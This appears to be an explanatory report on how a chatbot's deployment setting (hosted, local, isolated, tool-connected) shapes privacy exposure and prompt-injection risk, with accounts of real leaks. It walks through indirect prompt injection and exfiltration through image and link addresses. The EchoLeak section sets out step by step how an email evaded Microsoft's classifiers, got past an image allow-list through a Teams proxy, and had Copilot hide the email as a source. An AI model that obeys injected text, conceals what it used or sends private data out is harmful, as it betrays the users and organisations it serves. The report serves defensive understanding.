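# Web-connected and isolated chatbots: how the deployment setting changes the risks of data exposure and manipulation

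## What a chatbot can read, what it can send, and where it runs

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions with text from a large language model, a system that learned from a large body of writing to predict how a passage continues. Some chatbots run on the provider's servers and others on the user's own machine. Some can search the web and read the user's mail, while others receive only what the user types. A chatbot's deployment setting is where its model runs, what it can read and what it can send. This setting determines who can see the user's text, who else can insert text into the model's input, and whether private data can get out.

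Asking only whether a chatbot is online or offline, as people often do, misses differences in what it can read, what it can send, and where it runs. Someone who switches off web search in ChatGPT still sends every message to OpenAI's servers. A model running on a laptop with a search tool sends nothing to a model provider, but it sends queries to a search engine and reads pages that strangers wrote.

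### From question to answer

The chatbot's software joins the text the user types, called the prompt, to the operator's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached files, and sometimes notes saved from past chats, which providers call memories. The result is a single stretch of text called the context window, which the model reads in full before it answers.

Every prompt to a hosted model leaves the user's machine, because the model runs on a provider's servers. A local model runs on hardware that the user or the organisation controls, so the prompt can stay there. Open-weight models make local use possible because anyone can download and run their files.

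A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, such as search the web, open a page, run code or send mail, it needs a function called a tool. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context window. The model then reads the whole context again and either writes another request or answers.

A chatbot's web searches can reveal details about the user and their work. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites the user's question into one or more queries and sends them to outside search providers. A researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs against a target called CCR8 might become a short query about CCR8 immunotherapy, followed by a narrower one about a compound named in the first results. The chatbot can also send the user's rough location and draw on saved memories to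 word the query, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan restaurants there. OpenAI does not pass on the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or account details. For company and university workspaces, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* describes a similar separation for queries sent to Microsoft's Bing. This hides who is asking, but the search provider still receives any secret contained in the query.

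When a chatbot opens a web page, its software contacts the website's server, which receives the exact address requested. The page's text then enters the chatbot's context window. That can include text a human visitor would not notice, such as white letters on a white background.

A connector links the chatbot to the user's mail, files or other accounts. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's connectors "apps", and depending on the app, they can find and summarise documents or create and change them. Data moves in both directions. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that the connected service may receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories and the user's IP address. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also use information from a connected app to write the queries it sends to the web, although some connected sources restrict this. Users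 may not expect this link between a company drive and a web search, which arises because both share the chatbot's context window.

A chatbot with no tools may still have an outbound channel, which is any route by which data can leave a system. If its reply includes an image stored on an outside server, the chat window requests the image from that server, and the image's address can contain data. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI security, described this as a long-standing leak in ChatGPT when OpenAI began to fix it in December 2023.

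### Three questions and five settings

It helps to ask separately where the model runs, what untrusted content it can read, and what outbound channels it has. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or the operator could have written, which includes most web pages and incoming mail. Five combinations of answers cover most of the chatbots people use.

| Setting | Where the model runs | Untrusted content it can read | Outbound channels |
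| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted with web and connectors | Provider's servers | Web pages, incoming mail, shared files, pasted text | Search queries, page requests, connector actions such as sending mail, images and links in replies |
| Hosted with search only | Provider's servers | Search results, web pages, pasted or uploaded text | Search queries, page requests, images and links in replies |
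| Hosted without tools | Provider's servers | Pasted or uploaded text | Images and links in replies, if the chatbot's window loads or shows them |
| Local with tools | The user's or organisation's hardware | Whatever the tools reach: local files, mail, web pages | Whatever the tools can contact |
| Isolated | The user's or organisation's hardware, with no route to outside networks | Files that someone copies in | None over a network |

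In the three hosted settings, the provider also receives the whole context window. The last column of the table omits this because it happens without an attacker, and the user accepts it by choosing the product. An isolated machine with no physical connection to any network is called "air-gapped".

Some products fit more than one row. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes hybrid assistants, common on phones, that answer simple requests on the device and send harder ones to a server. To check whether a feature runs on the device, the guide suggests disconnecting from the internet and seeing if it still works, which is a crude but good test. The guide also warns that a local model may leak data to third parties if it can search the web, because the searches themselves can contain that data.

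### Why a model can follow the wrong person's instructions

Early attacks on language models were designed for an attacker who typed the prompts. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model will later read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. In one demonstration, text invisible to visitors on a web page steered the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. The paper also lists less noticeable attacks, such as sending an email that an assistant will process or tampering with text that a visitor copies from a site and pastes into a chatbot. Offline models are exposed too, because someone can poison the files they retrieve.

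Older software has a similar problem, but programmers can fix it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never runs the data. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter sees the CV as data, but the model receives only a run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He concludes that programmers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL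 injection.

Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each part of the context window in tags that show its role (operator, user, web page and so on) and by training models to give text from a web page no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal activity reflects these tags. They built probes, small classifiers that read this activity, and trained them on identical passages in different tags, so that the tag was the only difference a probe could learn. They then tagged an entire conversation about gardening as user text. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, style outweighed the tag, and passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with 85% probability and as user text with 2%.

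The same effect appeared in 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that works through a task with tools) hand over data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. Tags therefore influence how the model treats text but don't determine it, and an attacker can counteract them by writing in the right voice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary". The paired test in Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* found that moving the model to the user's own machine doesn't change this.

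### The lethal trifecta

A model that obeys the wrong person can leak data when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination. Security specialists call the resulting theft exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it.

A chatbot can send data out without an obvious tool such as email. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how opening a web address can be enough. Hostile text causes the model to open an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end, and the attacker then reads the data in the site's request log. The user may see nothing, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

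This kind of theft fails if any one ingredient is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the message never reaches the context window. If it runs on a test mailbox with no sensitive data, the thief gets nothing of value. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must approve each draft, the inbox isn't forwarded unless that person approves carelessly. Meta's last category is broader than Willison's because it includes any ability to change things. Injected text can also make an assistant delete or buy things, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

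People want an assistant because it can read their own material and other people's, so removing either ability makes it less useful. Willison (2026) therefore argues that the outbound route is by far the easiest of the three to restrict, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* in ChatGPT takes this approach.

Partial limits on where a chatbot can send data are harder to judge. The most obvious is an allow-list, a fixed list of destinations that the system may contact. OpenAI points out that many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at an approved address and finish at an attacker's. OpenAI's own safeguard checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public pages, compiled without any access to user conversations. If it does not, ChatGPT tries another source or warns the user. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a rule that bars Claude from composing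 its own web addresses, and warns that some risk remains when Claude handles private data and untrusted text together. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher had found a gap in the version of this rule used in ordinary Claude chat and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap. That chat had no connector to a mailbox or a drive; the private data came from its memories of past conversations.

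Two other risks fall outside the trifecta. One is exposure without an attacker. The provider keeps the conversation, and staff may review it, a court may demand it, or a "share" link may turn up in a search engine. The other is an answer distorted by false content. Greshake and colleagues showed that injected text could make a chatbot misreport a document or hide a source, and that the model might run further searches to find support for the planted claim. Blocking the outbound route does not prevent this, because no data leaves, and Meta states that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response. The 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a security community, also has separate entries for prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and misinformation (reproduced in Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*).

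### The chance of a leak

The trifecta tells a user whether this kind of theft is possible. To compare settings it helps to know how likely it is, and for that the attack can be broken into a chain. Given private data within the model's reach:

chance of a leak = chance that the model reads hostile text × chance that the model obeys it × chance that a channel is open

Each factor is the chance of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. The middle one, for instance, is the chance that the chatbot obeys the hostile text once it is in the context window. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which an attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

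Researchers have measured the middle factor most, and they report it as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, an advantage few real attackers have. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

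Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also reports that on a test from the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

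An attack that rarely works can still succeed if it is tried often enough. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one page in 1,000 carries hostile text, that the model obeys one such page in 50, and that it always has a channel for sending data out. The chance of a leak is then one in 50,000 per page, so an organisation whose assistants open 100,000 pages a week should expect two leaks a week.

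Each factor also depends on something different. An attacker who emails the victim's assistant directly raises the first factor close to certainty, however rare malicious web pages are. Better training lowers the middle factor, but nobody can show that it has reached zero. The last factor depends on the software around the model, and engineers can sometimes reduce it to zero. The whole product is then zero, however easily the model is manipulated.

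### One task in five settings

Suppose a purchasing manager wants to know whether the firm's confidential contract with its current supplier has better terms than the prices a rival supplier has published on the web. The rival would like to know what the firm pays now. The current supplier would like its contract to look good and probably drafted it, so the contract is untrusted content, like the rival's web page.

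**Hosted with web and connectors.** The manager only types a one-sentence question, which goes to the provider. The connector then retrieves the contract from the company's file store, so the provider holds that text too, and the file store may receive relevant parts of the conversation. Next, the chatbot searches the web. Connected files can inform its queries, so a product name or a price from the contract could reach a search company. A query that names both firms reveals the deal even without an account number. Finally, the chatbot opens the rival's page, which puts the rival's text in the same context window as the contract.

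Anyone who can write on that page, including the rival, a customer leaving a review, or an intruder who has altered the site, can now give the model instructions. Hidden text might include an instruction to request a web address that contains the current unit price. If the model complies and no safeguard stops the request, the price appears in the rival's server log. Even an established company may plant such text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, a large seller of computing services, sent AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data as part of its measures against abuse, and has promised to stop.

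A **hosted chatbot with search only** cannot fetch the contract, so the manager has to upload it. After that, the provider, the search company and the rival's server receive much the same information as in the earlier case, and the hidden line has the same chance to influence the chatbot. But a successful attack could reach only this document and any saved memories, not the rest of the file store or the mailbox.

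The manager can do better by splitting the job. Meta describes a one-way switch, in which an agent gathers material from the web first and loses its ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal data. With memory off, the manager would look up the rival's prices in a chat that has never seen the contract, then paste the findings into a second chat with search off.

If the chatbot is **hosted without tools**, the manager has to supply both documents. The provider receives both, the search company receives nothing from the chatbot, and the rival sees an ordinary visit from a web browser. The manager may still copy hidden text along with the page, but the chatbot has few ways to send data out: an image in its reply, if its window loads images from outside servers, or a link that the manager would have to click.

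A **local model with tools** runs on the manager's own computer. With access to the right folder and a search tool, it can do the whole task by itself, and no model provider sees the contract. The search engine still gets the queries and the rival's server still gets the page request, now usually from the firm's own internet connection. If the model follows the hidden line, the price reaches the rival just as it would from a hosted chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic run address checks only in their own products, so nothing blocks the leak unless the manager's software has its own checks. This setting is a large improvement for a firm that worries mainly about the provider, but it may offer less protection against the rival than a hosted chatbot does.

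If the chatbot is isolated, someone has to save the rival's page on another computer and transfer the file, along with the contract if it is not already there. The model cannot look anything up, so the prices are as old as the copy. It also cannot send anything outside the firm, so a hidden request for the unit price would fail. But someone can also hide a false statement in the page that the rival's delivery charges no longer apply, or one in the contract that overstates the current supplier's discount. The model may use either statement in its comparison, and the manager would notice only by checking the figures against the originals.

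## Private chats that became exposed without any attack

Private chats can reach strangers without hidden instructions or a stolen password. In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT users published conversations by accident, ChatGPT passed some people's prompts to a search engine, a court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats, and a bankrupt chatbot company put its users' conversations up for sale. Only the search-engine leak required a chatbot with web access, while the other cases required only that the provider had a copy of the chats.

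### Shared chats in search results

When a ChatGPT user shares a conversation, OpenAI creates a web page with a copy that anyone with the link can open. In summer 2025, the sharing window also offered a tick box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A note in smaller, lighter text underneath explained that the chat could then appear in search results, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025). Ticking the box let search engines such as Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo list the page, as Constantinescu (2025) reported in *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*.

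The Washington Times (2025) reported that the business magazine Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 of these chats through Google. Some dealt with drug use, sex lives, mental health and traumatic experiences. OpenAI at first defended the option's label as "sufficiently clear", but on 31 July 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the option because people had too many chances to share something by accident. It also said it was working to remove the listed pages from search engines.

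To publish a chat, a user had to create the link and then tick the box. Even so, Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, concluded that a material number of people had done it inadvertently. Some had reason to be confused, because OpenAI at one point told users on its website that shared links were not designed to show up in public search results, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

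The total was probably much higher than 4,500. According to Bradshaw's (2026) guide for journalists, *How to judge (and minimise) the risk of using sensitive information*, Henk van Ess, who writes a newsletter on online research, used advanced search techniques to find more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Copies remained on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, after OpenAI removed the feature. OpenAI can take down its own page and ask Google to drop the listing, but neither step deletes a copy that someone else has made.

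Other chatbots had the same problem. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) read transcripts from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that were available through Google Search. In mid-2026, van Ess found another 90,000 shared conversations from several chatbots. He explained that people thought "share" meant sending a conversation, when it meant publishing it. EFF warns that the shared page may also show the user's name.

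### Prompts in Google Search Console

Text that seemed to come from private chats also appeared in Google Search Console, although the users hadn't shared anything. This tool shows website owners which Google searches led people to their sites. The entries are normally short phrases, but from September 2025 some owners saw much longer ones, sometimes more than 300 characters, in which people seemed to be asking a chatbot for help with relationship or business problems, according to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*. Jason Packer, who runs the analytics consultancy Quantable, reviewed 200 such entries on a single site. One appeared to come from an office manager planning how to announce a return to the office, Ars Technica's *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* reported.

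When ChatGPT searches the web, it normally sends the search provider a short query that it wrote itself. If the software instead sends the user's whole prompt to Google, Google treats it like any other search and can list it in the Search Console report of a site that appeared in the results. The site's owner, who has no connection to OpenAI or the user, can then read the prompt, including any names the user typed.

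OpenAI confirmed only that a glitch, since resolved, had affected a "small number of search queries", according to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* notes that the company did not directly confirm the leak Packer described and said only that it had fixed a corresponding error. The rest comes from outside analysts. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT leaked private chats into Google Search (again)* reported that Packer and another consultant, Slobodan Manić, traced the entries to ChatGPT's web browsing mode.

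Packer also suspected that OpenAI was scraping Google, which means running searches automatically and copying the results. The technology site The Information had reported this in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it. There is good evidence that whole prompts reached Google, since the entries read like prompts and OpenAI acknowledged a matching error. The evidence for scraping, which would explain how they got there, is weaker. The total is also uncertain, because the 200 entries on one site are a minimum and the phrase "small number" gives no figure.

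### Deleted chats under a court order

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that it had used millions of the newspaper's articles to train models without permission. Other news organisations are also plaintiffs. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. According to CyberInsider, the publishers argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to access paywalled articles, and that OpenAI's routine deletions might already have destroyed such evidence.

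The order applied to chats that users had deleted and to temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history. It also covered output from the API, which developers use to run OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI had kept API output for 30 days before the order, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

OpenAI objected that the order imposed a serious engineering burden and conflicted with European data protection law. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objections and pointed to OpenAI's terms of service, which allow the company to preserve data for legal reasons, Dataconomy reported. OpenAI's promise to delete chats was therefore already subject to this exception.

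OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025, under a deal between the two sides. The company still had to keep what it had saved before that date, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep data from any accounts that the Times had flagged, according to Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025). In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI said the newspaper was still demanding that it keep a set of user data from April to September 2025. So if an American deleted a chat in June 2025, it disappeared from their own history, but OpenAI kept its copy.

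The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. They first sought 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it expected to take about 12 weeks to anonymise (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI then resisted handing over those 20 million in full, arguing that 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. Judge Wang ordered it to produce them in November 2025. Her reasons included that a protective order was already in place and that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was still at risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that by early December the court had again rejected OpenAI's effort to withhold the logs.

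This is a much narrower exposure than a public web page. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and a protective order limits what the recipients can do with confidential material. But removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Bradshaw warns of "jigsaw identification", in which someone works out who a person is by combining several details that look harmless. A long chat may contain many such details.

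The dispute over the logs was still going in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years tools that could find their work in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also cited testimony that OpenAI had stored about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use before the Times sued, Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for InternetUA. If that is right, OpenAI was already keeping these chats for its own purposes before any judge told it to. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, which could decide copyright claims without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

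Most legal demands are smaller and concern particular people. OpenAI received 75 government requests for chat content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 cases, according to transparency report figures reproduced by Bradshaw. Investigators can also start from a prompt and ask who typed it, as a warrant in October 2025 showed. Bradshaw adds that US courts have indicated that chats with AI tools don't have the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer.

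### Character.AI's archive for sale

Character.AI offers long role-playing conversations with invented characters and stores every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and those assets included the chats.

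The archive proposed for auction covers more than 21 million US accounts, of which more than 2.1 million belong to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Some of the chats are sexually explicit. In others, people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts.

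The first known bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The original price was $10 million. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

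On 18 November Oregon's attorney general announced that he had secured a court-appointed monitor to review any sale of user data, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe*. Five days later a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general filed an objection. They argued that Character.AI's privacy promises would not bind the buyer, which could refuse users' deletion requests and resell the data. They also argued that bankruptcy does not release a company from privacy law, including the federal rule against sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's permission. They asked the court to reject the terms and the lead bidder, and to require that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. The next day a judge nevertheless approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

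Both sides could quote the privacy policy. It stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but another clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, let the company disclose certain information in a merger or a "sale of company assets". That clause covers almost exactly what happened, though a user who read only the first statement would have expected the chats to stay with Character.AI.

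Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and associated data. The company denies that it is selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will continue to run the service. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month if the court approves it.

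Excluding minors meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, at least for users Character.AI knows are under 18. The chats of a 15-year-old who gave a false age may still be transferred. For adults, the announcement includes only the buyer's commitment to maintain existing privacy standards. It mentions no specific limit on how the buyer may use their chats and no option to have them deleted before the sale.

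### What another setting would have changed

| Case | Needed the chatbot to search the web | Needed a copy on the provider's servers | Would a local model have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared chats in search results | No | Yes, on a public page | Yes, unless the user posted the chat online in some other way |
| Prompts in Search Console | Yes | No, the prompt only had to pass through | Yes if it had no search tool; otherwise its own queries could leak |
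| Court-ordered retention | No | Yes | Yes, though a court can also demand a user's own files |
| Character.AI sale | No | Yes | Yes |

Switching off web search would therefore have prevented only the Search Console leak. Temporary chats normally leave less on the provider's servers, but the 2025 order also applied to them. A local model leaves no copy with the provider, even if the model is connected to the web, as long as the conversation stays on the user's own hardware. The user is then responsible for protecting that conversation, which a stolen laptop or a careless backup could expose.

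### What providers do with the copy

On a hosted chatbot, the type of account determines much of what happens to a user's text. Aalto University's course page *Privacy and Security Risks* distinguishes three questions that users often confuse: whether the provider trains models on a conversation, how long it stores the conversation, and whether the chatbot remembers it in later chats. Changing one setting doesn't necessarily change the others, so someone who opts out of training may still have years of chats in their history.

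Rules on training with users' chats differ most clearly by account type. According to Bradshaw, free consumer accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude allow training by default, but users can opt out. Training is usually off by default for business accounts and API access. Bradshaw also quotes an analysis of Anthropic's privacy policy, which found that even if a user opts out, the company may train on conversations its systems flag for safety review, and that the policy does not define what triggers a flag.

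The risk of exposure through training is easy to overestimate. Bradshaw knows of no publicly documented case of a chatbot handing one user's document to another, though many people worry about this. Training spreads a document's contents across a vast number of learned associations between words, so one more memo about Microsoft's hiring policy would hardly affect the chatbot's answers. He considers a list of victims' names riskier, because the model may have seen little else about those people and could reproduce the connection between them. Researchers have extracted memorised text, including personal information, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. EFF also notes that providers typically cannot remove the influence of someone's data from a model after training on it.

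Retention periods vary even within a single product. Some providers keep ordinary chats indefinitely. According to EFF, as of August 2026, Gemini kept temporary chats for 72 hours, while ChatGPT and Claude kept them for 30 days. For some accounts, the provider promises "zero data retention", meaning it does not store the text after processing it. This removes more risk than opting out of training does, because a court or a buyer cannot obtain text that the provider has not kept.

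**Human review** of chats happens for several reasons, and turning off training affects only one of them. Providers pay people to compare and rank answers from a small sample of conversations, and use the results to improve the model. Engineering, support and safety staff may also have permission to open a chat because a system flagged it, a customer asked for help, or the law requires it. Business and developer accounts that keep training off should avoid the first kind of review, but the provider's contract can still allow the second. An employee is unlikely to read any particular chat because there are so many.

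### What employees paste

An organisation can negotiate good terms and still lose control of its data if staff use other accounts. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature* cites a survey by Gusto, a payroll-software company, in which 45% of staff had used AI tools without first consulting their boss. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't show what people pasted into the tools, but it suggests that many employees choose the tool, and presumably the account, for themselves. On a free personal account, consumer terms apply to the firm's text. Training is on by default, the chat sits in the employee's own history, and the employer has no contract under which to demand its deletion.

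In the best-known example, from spring 2023, engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting into ChatGPT to get help with their work. Samsung was worried that it could not retrieve or delete text held on another company's servers, and in May it banned such tools on its own devices.

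## Leaks triggered by text the assistant read: Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and AI browsers

In early 2025, an outsider could have sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak internal documents when an employee asked it an ordinary question. Unlike Samsung's engineers, who chose to paste their code, the employee would not have chosen to share anything. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. They published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

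### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

To answer a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the context window. Only employees can open Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox it searches. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers used one email to make Copilot leak data.

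The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, programs trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them from reaching the model. The researchers managed this by wording the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia thinks this kind of screening is hard to get right because developers have few real attacks to train on and an attack can take any topic, tone or language. Normal office mail also contains many requests, which makes an attack worded as one harder to spot.

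Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It reads only the passages that its search returns for a question, so it would find a short email on one subject only when someone asked about that subject. The researchers sent a long email that covered many routine office matters, and Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Ravia describes no safeguard at this stage. Copilot could leave strangers' mail out of the search, but people also use it to find out what customers and suppliers have written.

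Once the email was in the context window, the model followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there, which would come from other documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. This breaks an old rule of computer security, least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. The outsider had no right to read the company's files, but Copilot did, and the email made Copilot use that access for the outsider.

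Microsoft had put most of its protection into stopping data from leaving Copilot. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common format. The researchers' first version of the attack used such a link, which the victim still had to click. They then replaced the link with an image, because a browser loads images automatically.

The next obstacle was that the Copilot page could load images only from sites on an allow-list. The attack got around this through Microsoft's Teams service, which was on the list and part of which would fetch an outside address on request. The victim's browser contacted Microsoft's server, which contacted the attacker's server, and the stolen data travelled in the address. OpenAI has warned about nearly the same weakness, in which approved sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

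Copilot also normally names the documents it has used, which might have alerted the victim. The researchers' email asked its "recipient" never to mention the email, and Copilot did not name it.

Security specialists call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could then take anything in the context window, including the chat so far and any files Copilot had retrieved, but not the whole company archive at once.

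EchoLeak differed from an earlier Copilot flaw mainly in that it needed no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email caused Copilot to fetch private information from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

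Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, according to The Hans India's *AI Security Alarm*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The paper's wording is safer to rely on because Microsoft could have missed a theft.

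Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Aim sells a product to fill this gap, so it has an interest in that answer, but the answer is plausible because Microsoft controls the link filter and the image allow-list on its hosted service. Switching off web search would not have stopped the leak, because the data left through an image in the chat window. A local model with access to the same mailbox could leak in the same way if its chat window loaded outside images. The attack would have failed if Copilot had ignored outsiders' mail or if its chat window had not loaded any outside images.

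A related flaw in ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, did depend on web access. It affected Deep Research, a feature that reads many sources to write a report, when the user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and open the attacker's web address with the data attached. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. An agent that could read Gmail but not open web pages could not have leaked data this way.

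### ChatGPT's separate browsing model

OpenAI had also tried to protect users by keeping private data away from the model that reads web pages. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, found that ChatGPT opened pages through a second model, which identified itself as SearchGPT and could not see the user's memories or conversation. Tenable tested this by saving a memory that answers should contain emojis, and SearchGPT's answers contained none.

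This design is good in principle because it breaks the lethal trifecta. Even if a web page takes over SearchGPT, the model has almost no private data to leak.

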